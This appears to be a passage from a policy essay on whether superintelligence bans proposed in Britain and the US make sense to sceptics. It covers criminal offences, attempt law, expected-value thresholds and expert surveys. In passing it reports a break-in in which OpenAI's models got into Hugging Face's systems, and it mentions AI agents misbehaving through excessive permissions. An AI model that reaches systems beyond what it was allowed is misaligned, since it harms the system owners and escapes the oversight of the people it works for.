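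A sceptic has a better chance of acquittal on the recklessness offence. It requires a "substantial risk" that the work could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, and a defendant could call Landgrebe and Smith to testify as experts that there is none. But clause 8 presumes such a risk whenever the work is materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill. It is unclear whether a defendant may rebut this presumption. The next subsection, on ignoring the official precautions, allows for "evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that the drafters deliberately left those words out here. British judges have softened similar presumptions to protect the presumption of innocence, so the defence might still succeed.

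For companies, the maximum fine for the offences in clauses 7, 9 and 14 would be £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could have to pay £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction.

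A minister who accepted that superintelligence is impossible could not add any skills to the list. The draft allows an addition only if getting better at the skill is reasonably regarded as a sign of "proximity" to a superintelligence, and nothing can be close to a thing that can't exist. The draft would still require the home secretary to list the four named skills. The official precautions would also stay in place, because ministers would have to justify them by describing how training could improve a precursor skill, which it certainly can.

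The public would also pay, because the draft would require the government to hold a ministerial meeting on superintelligence in each half of the year, publish an annual report and rehearse its emergency plans every six months. The rehearsals might be useful anyway, since the plans also cover lesser AI systems that threaten national security. Because the offences apply only to work done at least partly in Britain, a company could legally move its laboratory to another country. If superintelligence is impossible, Britain would then lose the laboratory without making the world any safer from superintelligence.

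The restrictions could still do some good. People who don't believe in superintelligence can want fewer break-ins like the one Scripps News reports, in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government won't support Sobel's bill but has left open the possibility of narrower measures against threats to national security.

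To judge what a sceptic would lose under the bill, we can ask which restrictions Parliament would still want if nobody had thought of superintelligence. It would surely want to keep AI systems from helping people make biological weapons, and it might restrict autonomous hacking, with exceptions for companies like the engineer's. It almost certainly wouldn't threaten people with life imprisonment for training an agent that earns money, or for letting one design experiments to improve a translation program. The draft makes those activities serious crimes mainly because they might lead to superintelligence. If they can't, the sceptic is right that those restrictions do harm without any benefit.

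### The American pause

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply, and last just as long, even if superintelligence were proven impossible. It might last a long time, because the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would first have to hire staff and write rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the last big regulator it built largely from scratch, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until July 2013.

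Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Regulators would have full access to companies' systems, staff and buildings. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to take a dangerous system offline or disable it. Consumers could keep their current chatbots but might wait longer for better ones.

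The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would also still apply if superintelligence were impossible. The bill names several of these characteristics outright, which would undercut a defendant's argument that no characteristic "could lead to" something impossible. They include the capacity to deceive people, which any chatbot that can bluff at poker arguably has, and a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

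How much a sceptic should expect to lose from the pause depends on why they think superintelligence is impossible. Tim Dettmers expected the gains from building ever larger models to end within a year or two. If he is right, a pause on larger models gives up less than it seems to, though he also expects much from better software. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about the human mind as a whole and leaves plenty of room for specialised systems, so by their reasoning a pause could give up more. If AI algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a two-year halt to all AI research would give up a ninefold gain. The pause would give up less than that, because research on models below the threshold could continue.

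Even people who fear superintelligence may find this too much. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but didn't endorse their bill. He told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Trying to do the impossible

Parliament couldn't remove every cost by passing the one-clause ban, because English law also punishes attempts, including attempts that can't succeed.

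It didn't always do so. In 1973 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Haughton v Smith*. Police had stopped a van full of stolen corned beef, then let it drive on with officers hidden inside to catch the people waiting for it. Because the police had recovered the meat, it no longer legally counted as stolen. The judges held that Smith, who had helped to receive it, couldn't be guilty even of attempting to handle stolen goods.

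Parliament reversed this in the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which applies in England and Wales. Someone who intends to commit a serious crime and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it is guilty of an attempt "even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible". Under the Act, courts judge the person's intention by the facts as he or she believed them to be.

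The Lords at first declined to apply this fully. Bernadette Ryan bought a video recorder for £110 and later told the police she thought it was stolen. The prosecution couldn't prove that it was, so the courts had to treat it as an honest purchase. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) the Lords cleared her of attempting to handle stolen goods, because what she had done was innocent and her mistaken belief didn't make it a crime.

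A year later, in *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the Lords overruled *Anderton v Ryan*. Pyare Shivpuri had agreed to deliver drugs, and customs officers arrested him with a package of powder that he believed was heroin or cannabis. The powder was harmless vegetable matter, something like snuff, but the Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offence. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in *Ryan*, gave the main judgment and accepted that the earlier decision had been wrong.

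If the one-clause ban were law, a developer who starts a training run in order to operate the superintelligence she believes will result would be in much the same position as Shivpuri with his snuff. She could be guilty of an attempt even though she had no chance of succeeding, and the maximum sentence for an attempt is generally the same as for the full crime.

The cases differ somewhat, because heroin exists and Shivpuri merely had the wrong powder, whereas nobody could operate an impossible machine. The Act's wording seems to cover both. Read literally, it would also cover someone who tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll, though no sensible prosecutor would bring that case. Minnesota's law exempts attempts whose impossibility "would have been clearly evident to a person of normal understanding". A developer of superintelligence couldn't easily rely on such an exemption, because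 many eminent scientists think she might succeed.

A sceptic faces little risk under the 1981 Act, which requires intent, because it is hard to intend something you are sure can't happen. Under the one-clause ban, only people who believed superintelligence was possible and tried to build it would be at risk. ControlAI's draft doesn't protect sceptics in this way, so the engineer at the security company would be at risk.

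The United States has no general federal law against attempts, so Congress has to outlaw them crime by crime. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar extend the penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals, to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans or the pause. Federal courts don't normally accept a factual mistake like Shivpuri's as a defence.

Lawyers usually give two reasons for punishing attempts that were bound to fail. The person meant to do wrong, and might try again in a way that works. If superintelligence is impossible, no way will ever work, so the second reason disappears. The first is weaker than it was for Shivpuri, who knew he was breaking the law for money. A developer who hopes superintelligence will cure diseases would also know she was breaking the law, but she wouldn't think success would harm anyone. The law of attempts shows that a legislature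 can punish people for pursuing the impossible, but it gives a legislature that believes superintelligence is impossible little reason to do so.

### Perpetual motion without a ban

Governments have seen no need to ban perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible. Britain grants patents only for inventions "capable of industrial application" under the Patents Act 1977, and its patent office refuses perpetual-motion machines because they can't work. American patent examiners don't ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but their manual makes an exception for perpetual motion. In the 1980s Joseph Newman, a Mississippi inventor, sued the American patent office for refusing his "energy generation system". Government scientists tested it and found it always gave out less energy than it took in, and in 1989 an appeal court ruled against him.

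A patent office that rejects a perpetual-motion machine does the inventor little harm. Anyone may still build one, and the office could reverse its decision if the machine ran. The office can wait for proof only because a working perpetual-motion machine would be good news. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think a working superintelligence would be a disaster, so they don't want to wait for one to prove that it's possible.

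Pursuing the impossible can itself do harm. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. One of its reasons was that the search had ruined families, because mechanics had spent money, time and talent on it that could have gone into useful work. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban might prevent similar waste on a far larger scale. But companies that fail to build superintelligence may still produce good programming assistants, whereas the mechanics were usually left with nothing. So it is unclear whether a ban would save more than it lost.

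Investors may face the greater danger from an impossible product. From the 1870s John Keely raised large sums for a motor that supposedly ran on a newly discovered force. After his death in 1898, investigators found signs in his workshop that he had secretly used compressed air. Fraud law is the remedy for schemes like his. In March 2024 two American investment firms paid $400,000 in penalties to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Someone convinced that superintelligence is impossible would do better to ask for more such cases than for a ban, although a company that sincerely believes its own forecasts hasn't committed fraud.

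### The charge of pointlessness

Even if the one-clause ban imposed little burden, it could still be pointless, and some critics would object to it. They argue that talk about such a law makes the public believe superintelligence is possible and takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

ITWeb's sceptical columnist makes this complaint about talk of superintelligence in general, without discussing a ban. The columnist argues that companies promising extraordinary abilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how to govern those abilities. Questions about cost and evidence then sound like resistance to progress, while insecure products, surveillance, concentrated power and data centres' use of water and electricity get less scrutiny. The columnist says that when AI agents misbehave, investigators should look for excessive permissions and exposed passwords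 before anyone talks of machines that have "gone rogue".

Sobel's speech introducing the bill is open to this criticism. He told the House of Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that no one could control. If superintelligence is impossible, he was repeating a company's sales pitch and adding a frightening warning. A law that grants charters to a few large developers could also benefit those developers, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a small competitor can't.

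Supporters of a ban can reply that they didn't invent the goal of building superintelligence, and that it would be odd for legislators to ignore a dangerous project that some of the world's richest companies have announced. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in summer 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its only planned product was a safe superintelligence.

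The reply succeeds against anyone who says that the danger exists only in campaigners' imaginations. It doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, because Newman and many before him sincerely announced perpetual-motion machines. It also doesn't give the ban a point if the companies are bound to fail. But the announcements do show that there is real conduct for a law to regulate, with real side effects such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A sceptic can hardly complain that legislators take the companies' promises too seriously while asking investors and customers to ignore them. The sceptic can consistently say, though, that legislators should regulate the side effects and leave out the goal.

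According to Scripps News, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of AI companies. The audits would still be worth having if superintelligence were impossible.

Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained their greater concern.

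The experiment tested what people said just after reading a few headlines, and legislators' time is more limited than people's capacity to worry. Pinsent Masons gives the shortage of parliamentary time as one reason that private members' bills so rarely become law. If the Commons spends an hour on superintelligence, it can't use that hour to discuss surveillance. But bills as unlikely to pass as Sobel's take up little time.

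ITWeb's column also compares fears about AI with the panic over the millennium bug, the fault that threatened computers storing years as two digits. Commentators predicted an apocalypse, although engineers understood the fault and knew how to repair it. The comparison helps people who worry about AI at least as much, because one reason so little went wrong on 1 January 2000 is that governments and companies took the warnings seriously and spent heavily on repairs. It does support the columnist's preference for focusing on specific faults rather than general dread, since engineers in 1999 knew which lines of code to look for.

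### If the word has no meaning

The no-cost argument fails in a different way if "superintelligence" is incoherent. No system can break a law that forbids something impossible, and a company can prove its system doesn't with evidence that an honest official will have to accept. But if the law forbids something meaningless, no evidence could show that an official has classified a system wrongly.

Suppose two American companies train models of the same size with the same abilities. One calls its research group a superintelligence laboratory and the other calls its group "advanced products". If comparing their models' intelligence with ours makes no sense, the performance test in the Sanders and Casar bill can't distinguish the two companies. A prosecutor could still treat the first group's name as evidence of what the company was trying to build, and the company could reduce its risk of prosecution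 by renaming the group. A law enforced this way would punish companies for being open about their aims and make it easy for a hostile administration to single out a company it disliked.

The main worry is that the new department could do much of the damage without a trial, by refusing a charter or ordering a company to disconnect its model. Prison sentences are less of a worry because a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury. A company could challenge the department's decision in court, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. But a judge who rejected the department's interpretation would have to supply another, and if "superintelligence" really has no meaning, the judge's version would be as arbitrary as the department's.

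The British draft has less of this problem because it doesn't compare intelligence. Its vaguest power would let the home secretary, with a vote in Parliament, add skills that indicate "proximity" to a superintelligence. But the draft defines a superintelligence as a system that can defeat the police or the army, so people can argue about proximity with evidence.

A published list of domains and tests would reduce the danger in the American bill, because officials would make their choice once, in public, and it would apply equally to both companies. This would help even if the incoherence claim is right and superintelligence has no true definition for the list to capture.

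## How sure must a sceptic be for impossibility to count against a ban?

A person can think that superintelligence is probably impossible and still have good reason to accept a ban on it, just as householders buy fire insurance although their houses will almost certainly never burn down. Whether a sceptic should accept the ban depends on what would be lost under it and what it would achieve if the sceptic turned out to be wrong. If the stakes are high enough, being 95 per cent sure that superintelligence is impossible doesn't justify rejecting the ban.

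### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that superintelligence is possible. Let C be the harm the ban does to the public whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as lost research and unjust prosecutions. Let N be the net gain from the ban if superintelligence is possible, meaning the harm the ban prevents minus the benefits it gives up, before subtracting C.

If superintelligence is possible, the ban is worth N − C. If it is impossible, the ban is worth −C. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

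p(N − C) + (1 − p)(−C) = pN − C

So when N is positive, the ban is worthwhile only if

p > C / N

If C is 1 and N is 200, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. A sceptic would have to be at least 99.5 per cent sure that superintelligence is impossible before the ban stopped being worthwhile.

| C | N | The ban is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | p is above zero |
| 1 | 200 | p is above 0.5% |
| 10 | 200 | p is above 5% |
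| 1 | 2 | p is above 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Never |
| 1 | −50 | Never |

When C is zero, only complete certainty that superintelligence is impossible would make the ban pointless. But supporters think a ban that costs nothing would be nearly useless, in which case N would also be close to zero.

People disagree about N even more than about C. The following example, with amounts in multiples of the ban's cost, shows how N could reach 200. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a harm of 4,900, and would otherwise bring benefits worth 100. The expected harm is 490 and the expected benefit is 90, so preventing superintelligence gains 400. If the ban has an even chance of working, N is 200.

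If the chance of catastrophe is only 2 per cent, the expected harm and the expected benefit are both 98, so N is zero and the ban is a waste however likely superintelligence is. Below 2 per cent, N is negative. Enthusiasts think N is negative because, as Common Dreams reports, they expect superintelligent systems to help cure diseases, address climate change and eliminate scarcity. They and the sceptics oppose a ban for opposite reasons, and for the enthusiasts a higher p makes the ban worse.

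A conditional ban might only delay these benefits. If the delay meant losing 20 instead of 100, N would be about 39 even with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the threshold would be about 2.6 per cent.

The formula also needs a time limit. If superintelligence is possible but three centuries away, a thirty-year ban prevents nothing. So p should be the chance that someone would otherwise build it while the ban was in force. This helps sceptics such as Tim Dettmers, whose case rests on the cost of chips, because they only have to show that superintelligence won't arrive during the ban.

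### When a proof might be wrong

Some people put p at zero. In November 2026, after a Meta executive announced that superintelligence was arriving, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied on social media that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", according to Common Dreams. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a good argument for impossibility can't justify a p of zero. They were writing about safety reports on possible catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *given that the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

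P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

An argument for impossibility is the special case in which P(X | A) is zero. Let X now mean that superintelligence is possible. If a proof of impossibility is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and superintelligence is 50 per cent likely to be possible if the proof fails, then

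p = 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

That is ten times the threshold of 0.5 per cent. To reach the threshold, the sceptic would have to be 99 per cent sure of the proof. Alternatively, a sceptic who would give superintelligence only a 5 per cent chance without the proof reaches 0.5 per cent with it. The sceptic's estimate without the proof therefore matters as much as the proof does.

Published arguments contain errors fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, the true rate of serious error is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained mistakes, although most were slips in rounding or copying.

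Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out reactions in one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Arguments that superintelligence is impossible tend to have the same weakness. They rest on proven results, such as Gödel's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems, but the step from those results to what an actual machine can do is doubtful.

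A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York ran for five years on a safety case based partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth hadn't survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than the physicists thought. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Likewise, refuting a proof that superintelligence is impossible doesn't show that it is possible, so the example uses 50 per cent rather than 100.

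If there were two independent proofs, each 90 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that both fail would be 1 per cent, and p would fall to 0.5 per cent. But the existing arguments aren't independent. The no-free-lunch argument and the claimed proof about learning human behaviour fail for the same reason, so anyone who rejects one should reject the other.

Supporters of a ban have to discount their own arguments in the same way. Suppose their case for N = 200 has an even chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, superintelligence would be beneficial and N would be −100. The average value of N is then 50, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 2 per cent.

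### Would the same reasoning ban everything?

Since no argument is certain, it seems the same reasoning could justify banning almost anything that someone claims might end the world. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues discuss this case and reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the Earth, and the two risks cancel out.

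That reply doesn't fully apply to superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can describe how a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, but opponents can also describe how a ban might, for example by leaving the technology to a hostile government. These risks don't automatically cancel out, so both have to go into the estimate of N, which could end up much smaller than 200.

The philosopher Huw Price gives a better reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that someone could abuse this principle by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, but says that for AI, the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". A ban based on a p of 5 per cent and an N of 200 is much like ordinary insurance.

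The objection still works against some arguments for a ban. If a campaigner said that N was 10 billion, the threshold would be one in 10 billion, and no sceptic could be sure enough to reach it. Evidence about whether superintelligence is possible would then make no practical difference, which is a good reason to distrust any case for a ban that depends on such a number.

Price's principle also sets a threshold for taking a risk seriously, which is a much smaller step than banning something. He suggests a rough standard from commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A risk above that level deserves study, but that alone doesn't justify criminal penalties. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the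 innocent. Legislators who write a criminal ban have to worry about both kinds of mistake.

The British government's position fits this distinction. In a parliamentary answer of 3 December 2025 published by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan repeated the government's view that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies, among other things, whether people could lose control of autonomous systems. This research costs so little that even a small p would justify it. A government can consistently fund it and reject Alex Sobel's bill if it thinks the bill's costs are high or that cheaper measures would prevent most of the harm.

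### What experts expect

Surveys rarely ask whether superintelligence is possible. They usually ask when AI will reach some less demanding milestone. The answers still imply a minimum probability that the milestone is possible, because anyone who sees a 50 per cent chance of AI reaching it by 2042 must see at least a 50 per cent chance that AI can reach it.

The main recent sources are Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers since 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes that survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller poll by the publication Cybernews. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey conducted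 in 2012 and 2013, which is old but included direct questions about superintelligence.

| Survey | What would have to exist | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median expert: 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. If so, the median year is 2050 |
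| AI Impacts, December 2024, reported by Portfolio | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| Cybernews, October 2026, reported by Playtech | A system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 3.9% of researchers say nobody can build it; 22.3% say it already exists |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Median: 75% chance within 30 years of human-level AI |

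The Institute's target is lower than superintelligence, because a system could meet it and still lose to the best people in every field. The remaining 20 per cent covers impossibility, but also a system that arrives after 2100 or costs too much to run, and a panel that can't agree. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

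On these figures, p is well above 0.5 per cent unless the last step to superintelligence is extremely unlikely. If superintelligence had only one chance in ten of being possible once the Institute's target existed, p would be at least 8 per cent. It would be lower if the ban's time limit were shorter than the rest of the century, but the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that the system, if it comes at all, will come by 2039.

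The AI Impacts target is closer to superintelligence, though it does not require machines to beat humans by any particular margin and it includes physical work. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 survey at about 69 years and warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

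AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers, but only 10 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied. It thinks staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The Cybernews poll is weaker still, because it had only 103 participants, and the 3.9 per cent who say human-level AI is impossible were four people.

Forecasters may also be too cautious. The Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

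In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that data don't support an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Her objection also applies to any estimate of p. Price answers that engineers often have to work with rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in disaster, so the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of roughly a thousand, while the engineers, who knew the machine, came close.

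A legislator also doesn't need an exact figure for p. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, it makes no difference whether p is 5 or 50 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent it would, and the quality of the surveys would then matter a great deal.

Experts disagree much more about N than about p. In the Institute's survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster and 34 per cent slower. Few of these people think the technology is impossible, but that doesn't mean they support a ban.

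### Chess, atoms and hard benchmarks

People often answer sceptics by listing things that AI supposedly could never do and now does. A common example comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in a 1965 RAND Corporation report that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, a program from MIT beat him.

Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had only described the programs of the time. But he also argued that good chess players "zero in" on promising moves by an intuition that step-by-step programs lacked. Deep Blue had no such intuition, and beat Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right, though, that programs built from hand-written rules would struggle with common sense.

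More recent predictions have failed faster. When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve its hardest problems for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, and the best system at the time solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

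ARC-AGI-3, the newest of François Chollet's puzzle tests, puts systems into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that included memory-management features OpenAI designed. The Foundation reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

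Few people said that AI would never pass these tests, so the results refute few people. The tests' designers wanted problems that were hard for the AI of the day and expected systems to improve. High scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that AI's successes in mathematics don't by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating. Mathematical work is also unusually easy to check.

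The AI researcher Stuart Russell prefers an example from physics, which he uses in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn experts who dismiss superhuman AI. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day, and the first reactor ran nine years later.

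Famous failed claims of impossibility are a good warning but weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because people remember the failures better than the successes. Suppose experts have made 100 such claims and 10 were wrong. If writers retell eight of the wrong ones and two of the right ones, their readers will think that experts are wrong 80 per cent of the time. People rarely tell stories about the chemists who correctly said that they couldn't turn lead into gold by heating it with other substances.

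Optimists about AI have also made bad forecasts. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If failed predictions were enough to discredit a position, they would discredit both sides.

Asking why a claim failed is more useful. Dreyfus inferred what a machine would need to play chess well from how people play it, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument about the human mind has the same weakness. Rutherford argued from the methods he knew. He was right that bombarding atoms with particles took more energy than it released, but he hadn't thought of a self-sustaining reaction. Dettmers's argument about the cost of computing is closer to Rutherford's, and a new kind of chip or a much more efficient algorithm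 could overturn it. The argument against perpetual motion rests on the conservation of energy, so it doesn't depend on which methods anyone has thought of. No argument against superintelligence has comparable support.
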